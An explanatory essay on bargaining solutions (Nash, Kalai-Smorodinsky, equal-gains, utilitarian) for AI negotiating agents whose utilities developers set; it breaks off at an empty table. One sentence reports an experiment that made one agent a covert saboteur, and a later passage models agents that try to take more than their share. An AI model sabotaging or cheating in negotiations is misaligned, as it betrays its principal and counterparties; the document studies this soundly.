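# Bargaining and fair division among AI agents whose utilities are set by developers

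## What AI agents bargain over and what a utility scale means

Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, studies how parties with partly opposed interests share the benefit of an agreement. It grew out of a 1950 paper by the mathematician John Nash, and for most of its history the parties were people, firms and states. They now include AI agents, programs that negotiate on behalf of a person or an organisation (the agent's principal). PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press article, reports that such agents already negotiate supplier contracts. An agent needs some way to tell a good deal from a bad one, and very often it uses numbers that somebody chose.

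Suppose two agents must divide 100 chips, each worth one unit of computing time. Developer A has set its agent's utility at 1 point per chip, and developer B has set its agent's at 3 points per chip. If the agents fail to agree, both get 0 points. They can divide the chips however they like, but they can't exchange anything else. An even split of the chips gives A's agent 50 points and B's agent 150. An even split of the points gives each agent 75, with 75 chips going to A's agent and 25 to B's. Both divisions use every chip and leave both agents better off than they would be without an agreement. Whether either division is fair depends on what a point means.

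### The bargaining problem

The possible payoffs can be plotted on a graph with A's points on the horizontal axis and B's points on the vertical axis. If A takes every chip, the payoffs are (100, 0), and if B takes every chip, they are (0, 300). All the divisions that use the full 100 chips lie on the straight line between those two points, because A loses 1 point and B gains 3 for each chip that moves from A to B. If the agents may also leave chips idle, the possible payoffs fill the triangle between that line and (0, 0).

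A bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements, each side's payoff from each agreement, and each side's payoff if they fail to agree. Theorists write the set of payoff pairs as S and the pair that follows failure as d, the disagreement point. In the chip problem, S is the triangle and d is (0, 0). Theorists usually let the sides agree on a lottery too, such as a coin toss between two divisions, which fills the gaps in S when the goods come in whole units. An agreement is Pareto-optimal if no change to it would benefit one side without harming the other. Here those are the agreements on the sloping line, since anywhere below it an idle chip could still go to one of the sides. A solution is a rule that picks one agreement in every bargaining problem.

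In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) points out that the disagreement point differs from other outcomes because either side can bring it about alone, by refusing, whereas an agreement needs the consent of both. Kıbrıs also distinguishes using a bargaining solution to predict where bargainers will end up, as Nash intended, from using it to prescribe an agreement, as an arbitrator might. A program that computes agreements for AI agents uses the solution to prescribe.

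Once the graph exists, the chips are no longer used. Every solution in this tradition treats two negotiations with the same S and the same d as the same problem, even if one is about computing time and the other about fishing rights. Critics have long objected to this feature, which Kıbrıs calls welfarism. It matters a good deal for AI agents because a mediator (a program or institution that receives both sides' reports and computes or proposes an agreement) may receive only the points, and the agreement then depends on whatever went into them.

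### Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard account of such numbers in 1944. They showed that if a person's choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected number (the average weighted by probability). Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, explain how to find the numbers.

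Suppose a developer has a job that could finish today, tomorrow or never, and prefers those outcomes in that order. We assign a utility of 1 to "today" and 0 to "never", though both numbers are arbitrary. To find the utility of "tomorrow", we offer the developer a choice between tomorrow for certain and a lottery that gives today with probability p and never with probability 1 − p. The lottery's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. We adjust p until the developer is indifferent between the two. If that happens at p = 0.7, the utility of tomorrow is 0.7.

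Multiplying all three numbers by 50 and adding 20 gives 70 for today, 55 for tomorrow and 20 for never. The lottery is now worth 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, so the developer is again indifferent at the same odds. The same holds for every other lottery over these outcomes, so the developer's choices can't show which set of numbers is the "real" one. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does a × u + b, for any positive a and any b. Replacing one with the other is called rescaling.

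Rescaling preserves the ratios of differences between utilities. The step from never to tomorrow is 0.7 of the step from never to today, both in the original numbers (0.7 out of 1) and in the new ones (35 out of 50). The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as they are on a thermometer.

Other changes to the numbers do alter the preferences. Squaring the original set gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the order, but a developer with those utilities would give up tomorrow for a 60% chance of today, and the original developer would refuse. The numbers therefore describe attitudes to risk, but they don't show whether one party wants something more than another does, because the procedure only compares a person's options with that person's other options.

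B's agent is indifferent between 50 chips for certain and a coin toss for all 100 chips or none, whether it assigns 3 points to each chip or 1. Both options are worth 150 points on the first scale and 50 on the second. The two scales therefore describe B's choices equally well.

### How developers and users set the numbers

In practice, developers tend to skip the lotteries and write the utilities down directly, such as in the reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained language models to negotiate as sellers over contracts with seven to ten terms. They drew the importance of each term at random for each party, added up the results, and rescaled the total so that the seller's worst feasible contract scored 0 and its best scored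 1. The seller's reward was that score if it reached a deal and −0.3 if it did not, with small deductions for garbled or long-winded negotiation.

Here the developer chooses all the arbitrary parts of the utility scale. Zero is the utility of the worst contract, and one unit is the difference in utility between the worst contract and the best. The developer also chooses the utility of no deal, but that choice isn't arbitrary in the same sense, because it changes behaviour. With no deal at −0.3, the seller does better to sign the worst contract than to walk away.

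Developers can also put an agent's utilities in the instructions it reads before negotiating. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a private points table. One agent represented an invented firm, SkyDrop Logistics, in a dispute over kerbside freight depots that covered five issues. The firm's best option is worth 44 points on noise and environmental controls, 26 on workforce terms, and 10 on each of the other three issues, so a perfect deal is worth 100. If no deal passes, SkyDrop gets 62. The experimenters also made one party in each game a covert saboteur, in part by setting its no-deal payoff above 100, more than any agreement could give it.

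A price limit is a much less detailed instruction. In *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), the IT company Cognizant describes its demonstration in which each side supplies one private number. In one example, the buyer's side enters a ceiling of $1,000 and the seller's side enters a floor of $910. Each limit sets the price at which that side's gain is zero. The rest of the utility function comes from the assumption that every dollar beyond that point counts the same.

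Some agents get their preferences from a conversation. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its model Claude interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they would sell, what they would buy and how much they would pay. Anthropic then turned the answers into instructions for each person's trading agent. Such an interview yields asking prices and a rough idea of someone's tastes, but not a utility for every possible bundle of goods, so the agent has to fill in the missing utilities.

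A language model may also ignore the numbers in its prompt, whereas a classical negotiating program computes its offers from the numbers it is given. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives the case of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent closed at $900. Some prompts contain no numbers. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares language-model agents with older multi-agent systems, gives the example of an instruction to value long-term relationships over short-term gain. The utility function is then only implicit, and anyone who wanted to use it in a bargaining rule would have to infer it from the agent's choices.

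### Three readings of a utility number

B's "3 points per chip" may only record preferences. In that case, it means that B's agent wants more chips and is neutral about risk. The 3 is then arbitrary, because developer B could have written 1 or 3,000 and described the same agent.

Alternatively, the points may be amounts of some common resource, such as money. Suppose a chip earns A's principal $1 and B's principal $3. Then B's 3 points are worth three times A's 1 point, and an accountant could check this. This reading is natural in price negotiations, but it is easily lost when rewards are rescaled. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer whose reward for a deal was its budget minus the price, divided by the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and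 a price of $35, the reward is 15/20, or 0.75. If every figure is a hundred times larger, the reward is still 0.75. This stops expensive products from dominating the training, but it makes the reward a share of the available surplus, so two agents with equal rewards may have gained very different sums.

Agents that measure utility in the same currency can still disagree about what a good is worth. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller and a buyer whose agents estimate the value of a good from different information. The two agents can follow the same rule for dividing the surplus fairly and still fail to trade, because each applies the rule to its own estimate. If one agent thinks the good is worth $100 to the buyer and the other thinks $70, they disagree about how much surplus there is to divide.

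On the most ambitious reading, the points measure how much each principal benefits, so a chip does B's principal three times as much good as it does A's. Comparing amounts of money can't establish this, because $100 matters more to a student than to a bank, and neither can choices between lotteries. The evidence has to come from other facts, such as that B schedules hospital scans and A renders advertisements.

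Researchers often adopt this reading without much argument. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, builds a planning agent that gives rewards and penalties to other learning agents in order to maximise the sum of their original rewards, which he calls "a natural metric of how socially desirable an outcome is". That is hard to object to in the symmetric games he starts with, where both players face the same payoffs. Tabacof and Joglekar add up the utilities of buyer and seller and report the total as "joint welfare". The assumption matters more here, because they rescale each party's utility to run from 0 to 1, so a buyer with little at stake counts as much as a seller whose business depends on the contract. This seems fine as a convention for scoring a benchmark, but it would be a poor guide to who benefits.

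The choice of a bargaining rule depends largely on which of these readings holds. If the points only record preferences, a rule that responds to the 3 makes B better or worse off because of a choice of units. But if they measure dollars or benefit, a rule that ignores the 3 leaves out the most relevant fact about the case. Two developers who have never spoken may have different readings in mind.

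### The axioms

Theorists compare solutions by means of axioms, which are properties that a rule may or may not have. Six of them do most of the work:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never selects an agreement if some other one would benefit one side without harming the other.
- Individual rationality: neither side gets less than its disagreement payoff.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same payoff.
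- Scale invariance: rescaling either side's utilities does not change which agreement the rule selects.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable, but the selected one and the disagreement point stay as they were, the selection stays as it was.
- Monotonicity: if new agreements become possible and none disappear, neither side ends up worse off. (A weaker version protects a side only when the expansion leaves the other side's best possible payoff unchanged.)

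No bargaining rule satisfies all six axioms, though each sounds harmless. Nash proved that only one rule, the Nash solution, satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. That rule violates even the weaker version of monotonicity. At least one axiom therefore has to be dropped, and Kıbrıs notes that an axiom that suits one kind of negotiation may not suit another.

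Whether a bargaining rule should be scale invariant depends on what the utility numbers represent. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating over a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get 0 if the talks fail. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, sets the tariff at 1/2, and so does the equal-gains solution, which makes the gains as equal as possible. Doubling the Union's payoff to 2(1 − t) doesn't change its preferences. The Nash solution stays at 1/2, but the equal-gains solution moves to 2/3, where each side's payoff is 2/3, so the Union faces a higher tariff only because its numbers were doubled. Kıbrıs writes that such a rule treats payoff functions as "more than mere representations of preferences". This is a fault if the numbers represent only preferences, but it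 is the purpose of the rule if they represent something that the two sides can compare.

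## The case for the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

People who favour the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions argue that an agreement shouldn't depend on whether developer B writes 3 points per chip or 3,000, because no principal should gain or lose computing time over a choice of units. Nash (1950) worked from this premise in *The Bargaining Problem*. In his main example, Bill and Jack can swap nine small possessions but have no money, and he says their utility functions are "to be regarded as arbitrary".

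In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's total utility rises from 12 to 24 and Jack's from 6 to 11, so their gains are 12 and 5, and the product of the gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, with a product of 56. Multiplying all of Jack's utilities by 10 makes the product for every swap ten times larger, so the same swap still has the highest product. By contrast, the sum of the gains is at first higher if Bill keeps the ball (18 against 17), but after the change it is higher if he gives the ball to Jack (62 against 54).

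The argument is stronger for software than for Bill and Jack. Someone might suspect that human desires have a natural unit that economists haven't learned to measure, but an agent's unit is a number in a file that may change with the next release. Suppose developer B switches from 3 points per chip to 30, to match the format of another product. The agent still negotiates the same way and its principal still needs as many chips, but under the equal-gains solution B's share would fall from 25 chips to about 3.

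Scale invariance, symmetry and Pareto optimality are enough to settle the chip problem. Scale invariance allows us to divide B's points by 3, which makes the problem symmetric. Either agent can get anything from 0 to 100 points, and each chip given to one takes one point from the other. Symmetry and Pareto optimality then require 50 chips each. Any rule that satisfies all three axioms must therefore split the chips evenly, whatever points the developers assign. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy the axioms, so they differ only in problems that no rescaling can make symmetric.

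### Nash's theorem

To cover those other problems, Nash added independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only the Nash solution satisfies all four axioms. It maximises (x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. The theorem applies to every problem in which both sides can gain and can agree on lotteries.

It's easy to check that this rule satisfies the axioms. For example, rescaling utilities multiplies every product by the same number, and deleting an agreement with a smaller product doesn't change which agreement has the largest. Proving that no other rule satisfies the axioms is harder and takes four steps.

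1. Find the agreement with the largest product. Subtract each side's disagreement payoff from all its payoffs, then divide them by that side's gain at this agreement. The disagreement point is now (0, 0) and the agreement is at (1, 1), where the product is 1. Scale invariance means that we can solve this rescaled problem and convert the answer back.

2. Show that no possible pair of payoffs adds up to more than 2. Suppose (1.8, 0.4) were possible, which adds up to 2.2. Its product is only 0.72. But the sides could also agree on a lottery with a 10% chance of (1.8, 0.4) and a 90% chance of (1, 1), which has expected payoffs of 1.08 and 0.94. The product of those is about 1.015, which contradicts the assumption that 1 is the maximum. In general, if the lottery gives (x, y) with probability t, the product is 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1). When t is small the last term hardly counts, so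 the product exceeds 1 whenever x + y exceeds 2. All the possible payoffs therefore lie on or below the line x + y = 2, which has a slope of −1 and passes through (1, 1).

3. Draw a large square around all the possible payoffs, with one side on that line and with the diagonal x = y cutting it into two mirror images. Treat the whole square as a new bargaining problem. Symmetry puts its solution on the diagonal and Pareto optimality puts it on the line, so the solution is (1, 1).

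4. Go back to the original problem, which is the square with some agreements removed. The agreement at (1, 1) is still available and the disagreement point hasn't moved. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the solution is still (1, 1).

Step 4 draws most of the controversy, because the square contains agreements that were never available to the two sides. Nash defended the step by imagining two people who would regard (1, 1) as fair if the whole square were open to them. He argued that they should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue anything outside the smaller set, since it contains the bargain they would have made anyway.

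Maximising the product of the two sides' gains means comparing percentage changes. If a small change to the agreement raises one side's gain by 5% and lowers the other's by 3%, the product goes up. At the Nash solution, no such change remains. If each side starts with 50 chips, moving one chip raises one side's gain by 2% and lowers the other's by 2%, which makes the product slightly smaller. These percentages are the same on every utility scale, provided that both sides measure their gains from the disagreement point.

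### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Because the Nash solution weighs percentage gains against percentage losses, it can give an agent less when there is more to share. Suppose A and B can reach the payoffs (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), with A's payoff first, along with any lottery over these and the disagreement point (0, 0). The Nash solution is (0.75, 0.75). Now suppose the possibilities improve, so that the Pareto-optimal agreements form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). B's best possible payoff is now higher for every positive payoff to A, but the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so B's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

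*Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), a blog summary of the paper that introduced the rule, uses this example to explain what Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted to avoid. In their paper, *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), they replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with the weaker form of monotonicity, which applies only if the other side's best possible payoff stays the same. They proved that only one rule satisfies this condition together with Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance.

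The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule starts from the ideal point, which combines each side's best payoff among the agreements the other side would accept over no deal. The two sides usually can't both get their best payoff, so the solution is the last possible agreement on a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point. There, both sides get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the freight-depot dispute, SkyDrop's payoff is 62 points with no deal and 100 with its perfect deal. If the other parties would accept that perfect deal over no deal, SkyDrop's largest possible gain is 38 points, and a contract worth 81 points would give it half of that gain.

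In the example with A and B, the ideal point is (1, 1) both before and after the expansion. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77), so both sides benefit. A defender of the Nash solution can point out that moving from there to (1, 0.7) would raise A's gain by 30% and lower B's by only 9%. But it's hard to see why B should accept that argument, since B would have had 0.75 without the expansion.

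Kıbrıs gives a version of the following uniqueness proof. If we rescale utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1), the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same payoff k. A smaller problem that contains only (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (k, k) and the lotteries over them is symmetric, so its solution must be (k, k). The full problem contains the smaller one and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity neither side can get less than k in it. Since (k, k) is Pareto-optimal in the full problem, neither side can get more than k without the other getting less, so the solution is (k, k).

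The two solutions differ in the chip problem when B's capacity is limited. Suppose B's hardware can take at most 60 of the 100 chips. The Nash solution is still 50 chips each, because that division had the largest product before and is still available. A's largest possible gain is 100 chips and B's is now 60, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 chips and B 37.5, which is 62.5% of the most each could have had. The points per chip don't affect the result here either.

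If the cap is removed, B's best payoff goes back up to 100 chips, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution returns to an even split, and A gets 12.5 fewer chips, even though new agreements have become possible and none have disappeared. The weaker monotonicity axiom doesn't rule this out because B's best payoff has changed. Kıbrıs notes that the equal-gains solution, which compares the two sides' payoffs directly, is the only rule that combines full monotonicity with a few basic axioms, and it isn't scale invariant.

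Both rules still respond to the attitude to risk that an agent's utility numbers express. If A is neutral about risk but B's utility is the square root of its number of chips, B prefers a certain 50 chips to a coin toss for all 100. In the original problem without a cap, the Nash solution then gives B about 33 chips, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38. Kıbrıs reports the same figures for a tariff negotiation, and cites a general theorem that under either rule a side does better when its opponent is more averse to risk. This is somewhat plausible as a prediction, since a cautious bargainer is easier to pressure, but less so as a standard of fairness. It also gives developers a motive to misreport their agents' preferences.

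### More agents, fixed offers and unequal weights

The theory for two agents needs some additions before a mediator can apply it to ordinary software negotiations. With more than two agents, the Nash solution maximizes the product of all their gains. Five agents that value chips at different constant rates would each get 20 out of 100. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, Roth confirms that Nash's theorem extends easily to more than two agents, and adds that it still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that every agent gain something.

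The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fares worse. In a version of Roth's counterexample, three agents must choose between two plans, and they get 0 if they don't agree. Plan P is worth 1 to agents 2 and 3 and nothing to agent 1. Plan Q is worth 1 to agents 1 and 3 and nothing to agent 2. The agents can also agree to a lottery over the plans. A fair coin toss seems the obvious answer, and it is the Nash solution, with expected payoffs of ½, ½ and 1.

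Each agent's best payoff is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution must give all three the same payoff. But agent 3 always gets as much as the other two combined, so the payoffs are equal only if everyone gets 0, and the rule selects no agreement. If agent 3 could throw away part of its benefit, the rule would select ½ for everyone, which halves agent 3's payoff without helping the other two.

Roth proved that with three or more agents, no rule satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry and even a weak form of monotonicity that applies only when the expansion leaves the whole ideal point unchanged. If we enlarge the original problem to include every set of payoffs between 0 and 1 that adds up to at most 2, the problem becomes symmetric, so each agent must get ⅔. But every Pareto-optimal agreement in the original problem gives agent 3 a payoff of 1. The expansion therefore lowers agent 3's payoff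 by a third, even though each agent's best possible payoff is still 1.

*Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) keeps Pareto optimality and limits monotonicity to comparable problems. Its solution first maximizes the worst-off agent's fraction of its best payoff, then the next worst-off agent's, and so on. In the example with two plans, this gives fractions of ½, ½ and 1. A mediator that wants to apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky idea to many agents should probably use this version.

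The original Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can fail to select an agreement when a mediator has only a few complete contracts to choose from, and the principals may refuse to let a lottery decide. Suppose three contracts would give A and B gains of (9, 4), (5, 6) and (2, 10). The products of these gains are 36, 30 and 20, so the Nash solution is (9, 4). The original Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects nothing, because no contract gives both sides the same fraction of their best gain. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) uses a definition that still works, which selects the agreement whose smaller fraction is largest. Here the smaller fractions are 4/10, 5/9 and 2/9, so this rule selects (5, 6).

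That contract is a poor choice if lotteries are available, because a coin toss between the other two has expected gains of 5.5 and 7. Banning lotteries makes the set of possible payoffs non-convex, so a straight line between two possible points may pass through impossible ones, and step 2 of Nash's proof fails. Ties also become possible. If the only contracts give gains of (4, 1) and (1, 4), both products are 4, and the mediator needs another way to choose. Nakamura handles this by letting a solution select several agreements at once.

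Some non-convex problems cause no such trouble. Qin, Shi and Tan (2009), in *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution*, identify the largest class of well-behaved two-sided problems on which the standard theorem for the Nash solution with unequal weights still holds. They call the condition log-convexity. Logarithms are natural here because the agreement with the largest product of gains also has the largest sum of their logarithms. One example is a market with two producers whose unit costs are constant but different. A mediator for pricing agents could check the condition before relying on the theorem.

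Some negotiators also have a claim to more than an equal say. The weighted Nash solution raises each side's gain to a power, called its weight, before multiplying, and the weights add up to 1. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, A gets 60 chips and B gets 40, whatever points the developers assign. Kıbrıs notes that the weighted rules satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry. The weights might reflect what each side put into a joint project, or how many principals it represents. If three principals each get the full benefit of A's chips and only one benefits from B's, multiplying all four gains is the same as giving A a weight of ¾. But if developers may choose their own weights, the split again depends on arbitrary numbers they set.

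### Doubts about independence of irrelevant alternatives

Even if we accept that units shouldn't matter, there is still no agreement on which scale-invariant rule to use, and the 60-chip cap shows why. Nakamura summarises the usual complaint about independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is that the axiom keeps the outcome fixed even though removing agreements can shift the balance of bargaining power. The cap weakens B's threat to hold out for all the chips, because B can no longer use them all. On this view, the lost agreements were relevant even though nobody expected to sign them.

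Nash's defenders can reply that B was never going to get more than 50 chips, so a cap of 60 doesn't hurt it. They can also cite Kıbrıs, who reports that, in theory, patient bargainers who take turns making offers end up close to the Nash solution, though this is evidence about power rather than fairness. A mediator has good reason to take the cap into account if it shows that B needs less. But if the cap only removes agreements that B had no realistic chance of getting, the case for changing the split is weak.

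Nakamura shows that a mediator doesn't have to choose between the extremes. He weakens the axiom so that it applies only if all sides' best payoffs are equal to one another, both before and after the removal. With the other standard axioms, this leaves a family of rules that divide each side's gain by its best possible gain and multiply the results with weights that can differ from one agreement to the next. He compares the procedure to an arbitrator who consults several experts. Each expert dislikes inequality and weights the payoffs accordingly, and the arbitrator accepts the most favourable evaluation.

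The simplest case has one expert, who gives each agreement the lowest score that the permitted weights allow. If only equal weights are permitted, the result is the Nash solution. If all weights are permitted, the expert puts all the weight on the side with the smaller fraction, and the result is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Permitting weights between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to a compromise, which in the capped chip problem is 60 chips for A and 40 for B. This is progress in one sense, since the dispute is now about how much to favour the side that is further from its best outcome. But somebody still has to pick the range of weights, because the axioms don't determine it.

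*Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* (Rachmilevitch, 2015) shows that the Nash solution always lies between the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and the agreement that maximises the sum of the two sides' normalised utilities, which is a reason to see it as a compromise between them. With the cap in place, A gets 40 chips under the agreement that maximises the sum, 50 under the Nash solution and 62.5 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

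Both rules can also be derived without any axiom about adding or removing possible agreements. In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asks which division a society could enforce with the fewest resources. In one of his models, an agent may try to take more than its share. The other side detects the attempt with a fixed probability. If it does, the agent gets nothing, and otherwise the attempt succeeds.

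In the model, an agent that tries to take all 100 chips can expect to get 100 × (1 − r), where r is the chance of detection. With an even split, an honest agent gets 50 chips, so it gains nothing by cheating if r is at least 0.5. With a 60/40 split, the agent with 40 chips would cheat unless r were at least 0.6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution prevents cheating with the lowest chance of detection, because it gives the most tempted agent the largest possible fraction of what it could take. Tatur shows that different assumptions about enforcement lead to the Nash solution, or to an equal split of the money.

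Under this approach, the choice between the rules depends partly on how agents could cheat and what happens when they do, both of which a platform that monitors its agents could investigate. The approach also supports scale invariance, at least for two agents dividing a sum of money, because an agent's temptation to cheat depends on its preferences and not on the units used to represent them.

### What scale invariance leaves out

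Critics object that both rules ignore the scale of utilities, which sometimes carries information. Suppose a chip earns A's principal one cent and B's principal $1,000. If the principals can't exchange money, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions still give each side 50 chips. They would also split the chips equally if A used its chips for advertisements and B used its for hospital scans.

Defenders have a good reply when the two sides can pay each other. In the earlier case, a chip earns A's principal $1 and B's principal $3. The best plan is to give B all the chips, which earn $300, and have B pay A for them. Nash showed that when both sides value money at a constant rate, his solution gives them equal money profits, so B would pay A $150. Compared with an equal split of the chips, A makes $100 more and B makes the same amount. The chips' higher value to B's principal affects the result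 by changing which agreements are possible. The payment would still be $150 if developer B assigned seven points to each dollar, or seven hundred.

This doesn't help much with the hospital. The benefit of a scan goes largely to patients, and the scheduling agent may have no budget to buy chips from an advertiser. Defenders can still argue that the number in B's file doesn't prove that B's chips do more good, since A's developer could have typed a larger one. That is a strong argument against trusting a number just because a developer supplied it, but it is much weaker if the mediator has independent evidence, such as records of how many patients are waiting.

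Nakamura accepts the same limit. He writes that if an arbitrator already has a standard for weighing one side's welfare against the other's, the objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives loses its force, and scale invariance becomes the questionable axiom. An arbitrator who ranks agreements by a fixed standard has no reason to change the choice when a lower-ranked agreement disappears, but does need to know whether a point stands for a cent or for $1,000. The arbitrariness of developers' units is then no longer a reason to give each side 50 chips.

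## The case for comparing gains between agents

When people call a deal unfair, they often mean that one side gained much less than the other. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't compare the two sides' gains, because they are scale-invariant. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* quotes a standard economics textbook as saying that a scale-invariant solution does not "in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities". If fairness depends on how much each side gains compared with the other, such a solution can be fair only by chance.

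The alternative is to compare the two sides' gains. This makes sense only if their utilities are on a common scale, such as willingness to pay, as Rachmilevitch (2012) notes in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. On that scale, the equal-gains solution gives both sides the same gain, and the utilitarian solution maximises the sum of their gains.

### The equal-gains solution

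The equal-gains solution starts at the disagreement point and raises both payoffs by the same amount until no further equal increase is possible. In the chip problem, A gets 75 chips and B gets 25, which gives each agent 75 points. Saglam notes that the philosopher John Rawls recommended this rule in 1971 and that the economist Ehud Kalai characterised it in 1977. Kalai also described a wider family of proportional solutions, which keep the two gains in a fixed ratio, such as 2 to 1.

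The main argument for equal gains relies on full monotonicity, the axiom that new possibilities should never hurt anyone. Let k be the largest equal gain both sides can get, with payoffs measured from the disagreement point. In a smaller problem where each side can get anything from 0 to k, independently of the other, (k, k) is the best outcome for both. This problem is also symmetric, so any sensible rule selects (k, k). If the sides can waste some of their payoff, the full problem includes all of these outcomes, so by monotonicity neither side can get less than k in it. If (k, k) is also Pareto-optimal in the full problem, neither side can get more without the other getting less, so the solution is (k, k).

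Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, derived the equal-gains solution from other conditions, one of which concerns sequences of bargaining problems. Suppose the agents first divide 40 chips, then treat that division as the disagreement point for talks about all 100. Under the equal-gains solution, A gets 30 chips in the first round and 45 more in the second, for a total of 75, the same as in a single round. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution doesn't have this property. If B can use at most 60 chips, A gets 62.5 in a single round but only 56 in two, so the agents would first have to bargain over the agenda.

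Myerson's theorem shows that a rule that satisfies his conditions must equalise gains on *some* utility scale, but the scale only has to rank each side's outcomes in that side's order of preference. A mediator that accepts the conditions therefore knows that it should compare gains, but not in which units.

Another argument starts from each side's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets without an agreement. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* shows that, for two sides, equal gains is the only rule that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meets some standard requirements, and always raises a side's payoff when its disagreement payoff rises. The Nash solution can violate the last condition. In the earlier example where A and B could reach (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), suppose A's disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 0.1. The Nash solution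 stays at (0.75, 0.75), while the equal-gains solution moves to (0.775, 0.675).

### The utilitarian solution

The utilitarian solution gives all 100 chips to B, because each chip adds 3 points to the total if B gets it and only 1 if A does. A gets nothing, which is no better than failing to agree. The best-known argument for adding up utilities this way is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), which studies how agents that can't communicate might compromise, states a version of it.

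Suppose a mediator ranks lotteries by expected utility, as the agents do, and considers one option at least as good as another whenever every agent does. The mediator must then rank two options equally if they give every agent the same payoffs, so only the payoffs count. A coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 300) has expected payoffs of (50, 150), so the value the mediator assigns to (50, 150) must be exactly halfway between the values of the other two pairs. For this to hold for every lottery, the mediator must value each agreement by a weighted sum of the agents' payoffs. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. The utilitarian solution makes them equal, which is reasonable only if a point means the same thing for both agents.

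The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise that Harsanyi's results don't extend well to Leonard Savage's framework, which economists usually treat as canonical and in which people act on their own probabilities. If two agents disagree about how likely a data centre is to open on time, the mediator needs a way to combine their beliefs as well as their utilities.

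Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, gives a different argument, which depends on when the mediator decides. Suppose there are 100 chips to divide, and a coin toss will determine which agent values each chip at 3 points and which at 1. If the mediator waits for the toss and then equalises gains, each agent gets 75 points whichever way the coin lands. If it commits to giving all the chips to the agent that values them more, each agent has a 50% chance of 300 points, for an expected gain of 150, so both prefer this plan before the toss.

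An equal-gains mediator that chose before the toss would also prefer that plan, since both agents expect 150 points. So its choice depends on the timing, whereas a utilitarian mediator chooses the same plan before and after. Myerson's linearity condition requires that timing make no difference, and he shows that any Pareto-optimal rule that satisfies it must be utilitarian. He also considers a weaker condition, concavity, under which agreeing in advance may help the agents but must not hurt either of them. Any rule that satisfies concavity, Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives must be either utilitarian or equal-gains.

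This argument is persuasive for agents that will meet many times in changing roles, because their gains in some negotiations will make up for their losses in others. It's much less persuasive in the original chip problem, where A's agent already knows that it values chips at 1 point and has no obvious reason to accept nothing because of a coin toss that never happened.

### How the points per chip change the result

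Both solutions depend on the number that B's developer wrote down. If B gets b points per chip, the equal-gains solution gives B 100/(1 + b) chips. The utilitarian solution gives B all the chips if b is above 1 and none if it is below 1.

| B's points per chip | Equal gains: chips for A and B | Utilitarian: chips for A and B |
|---|---|---|
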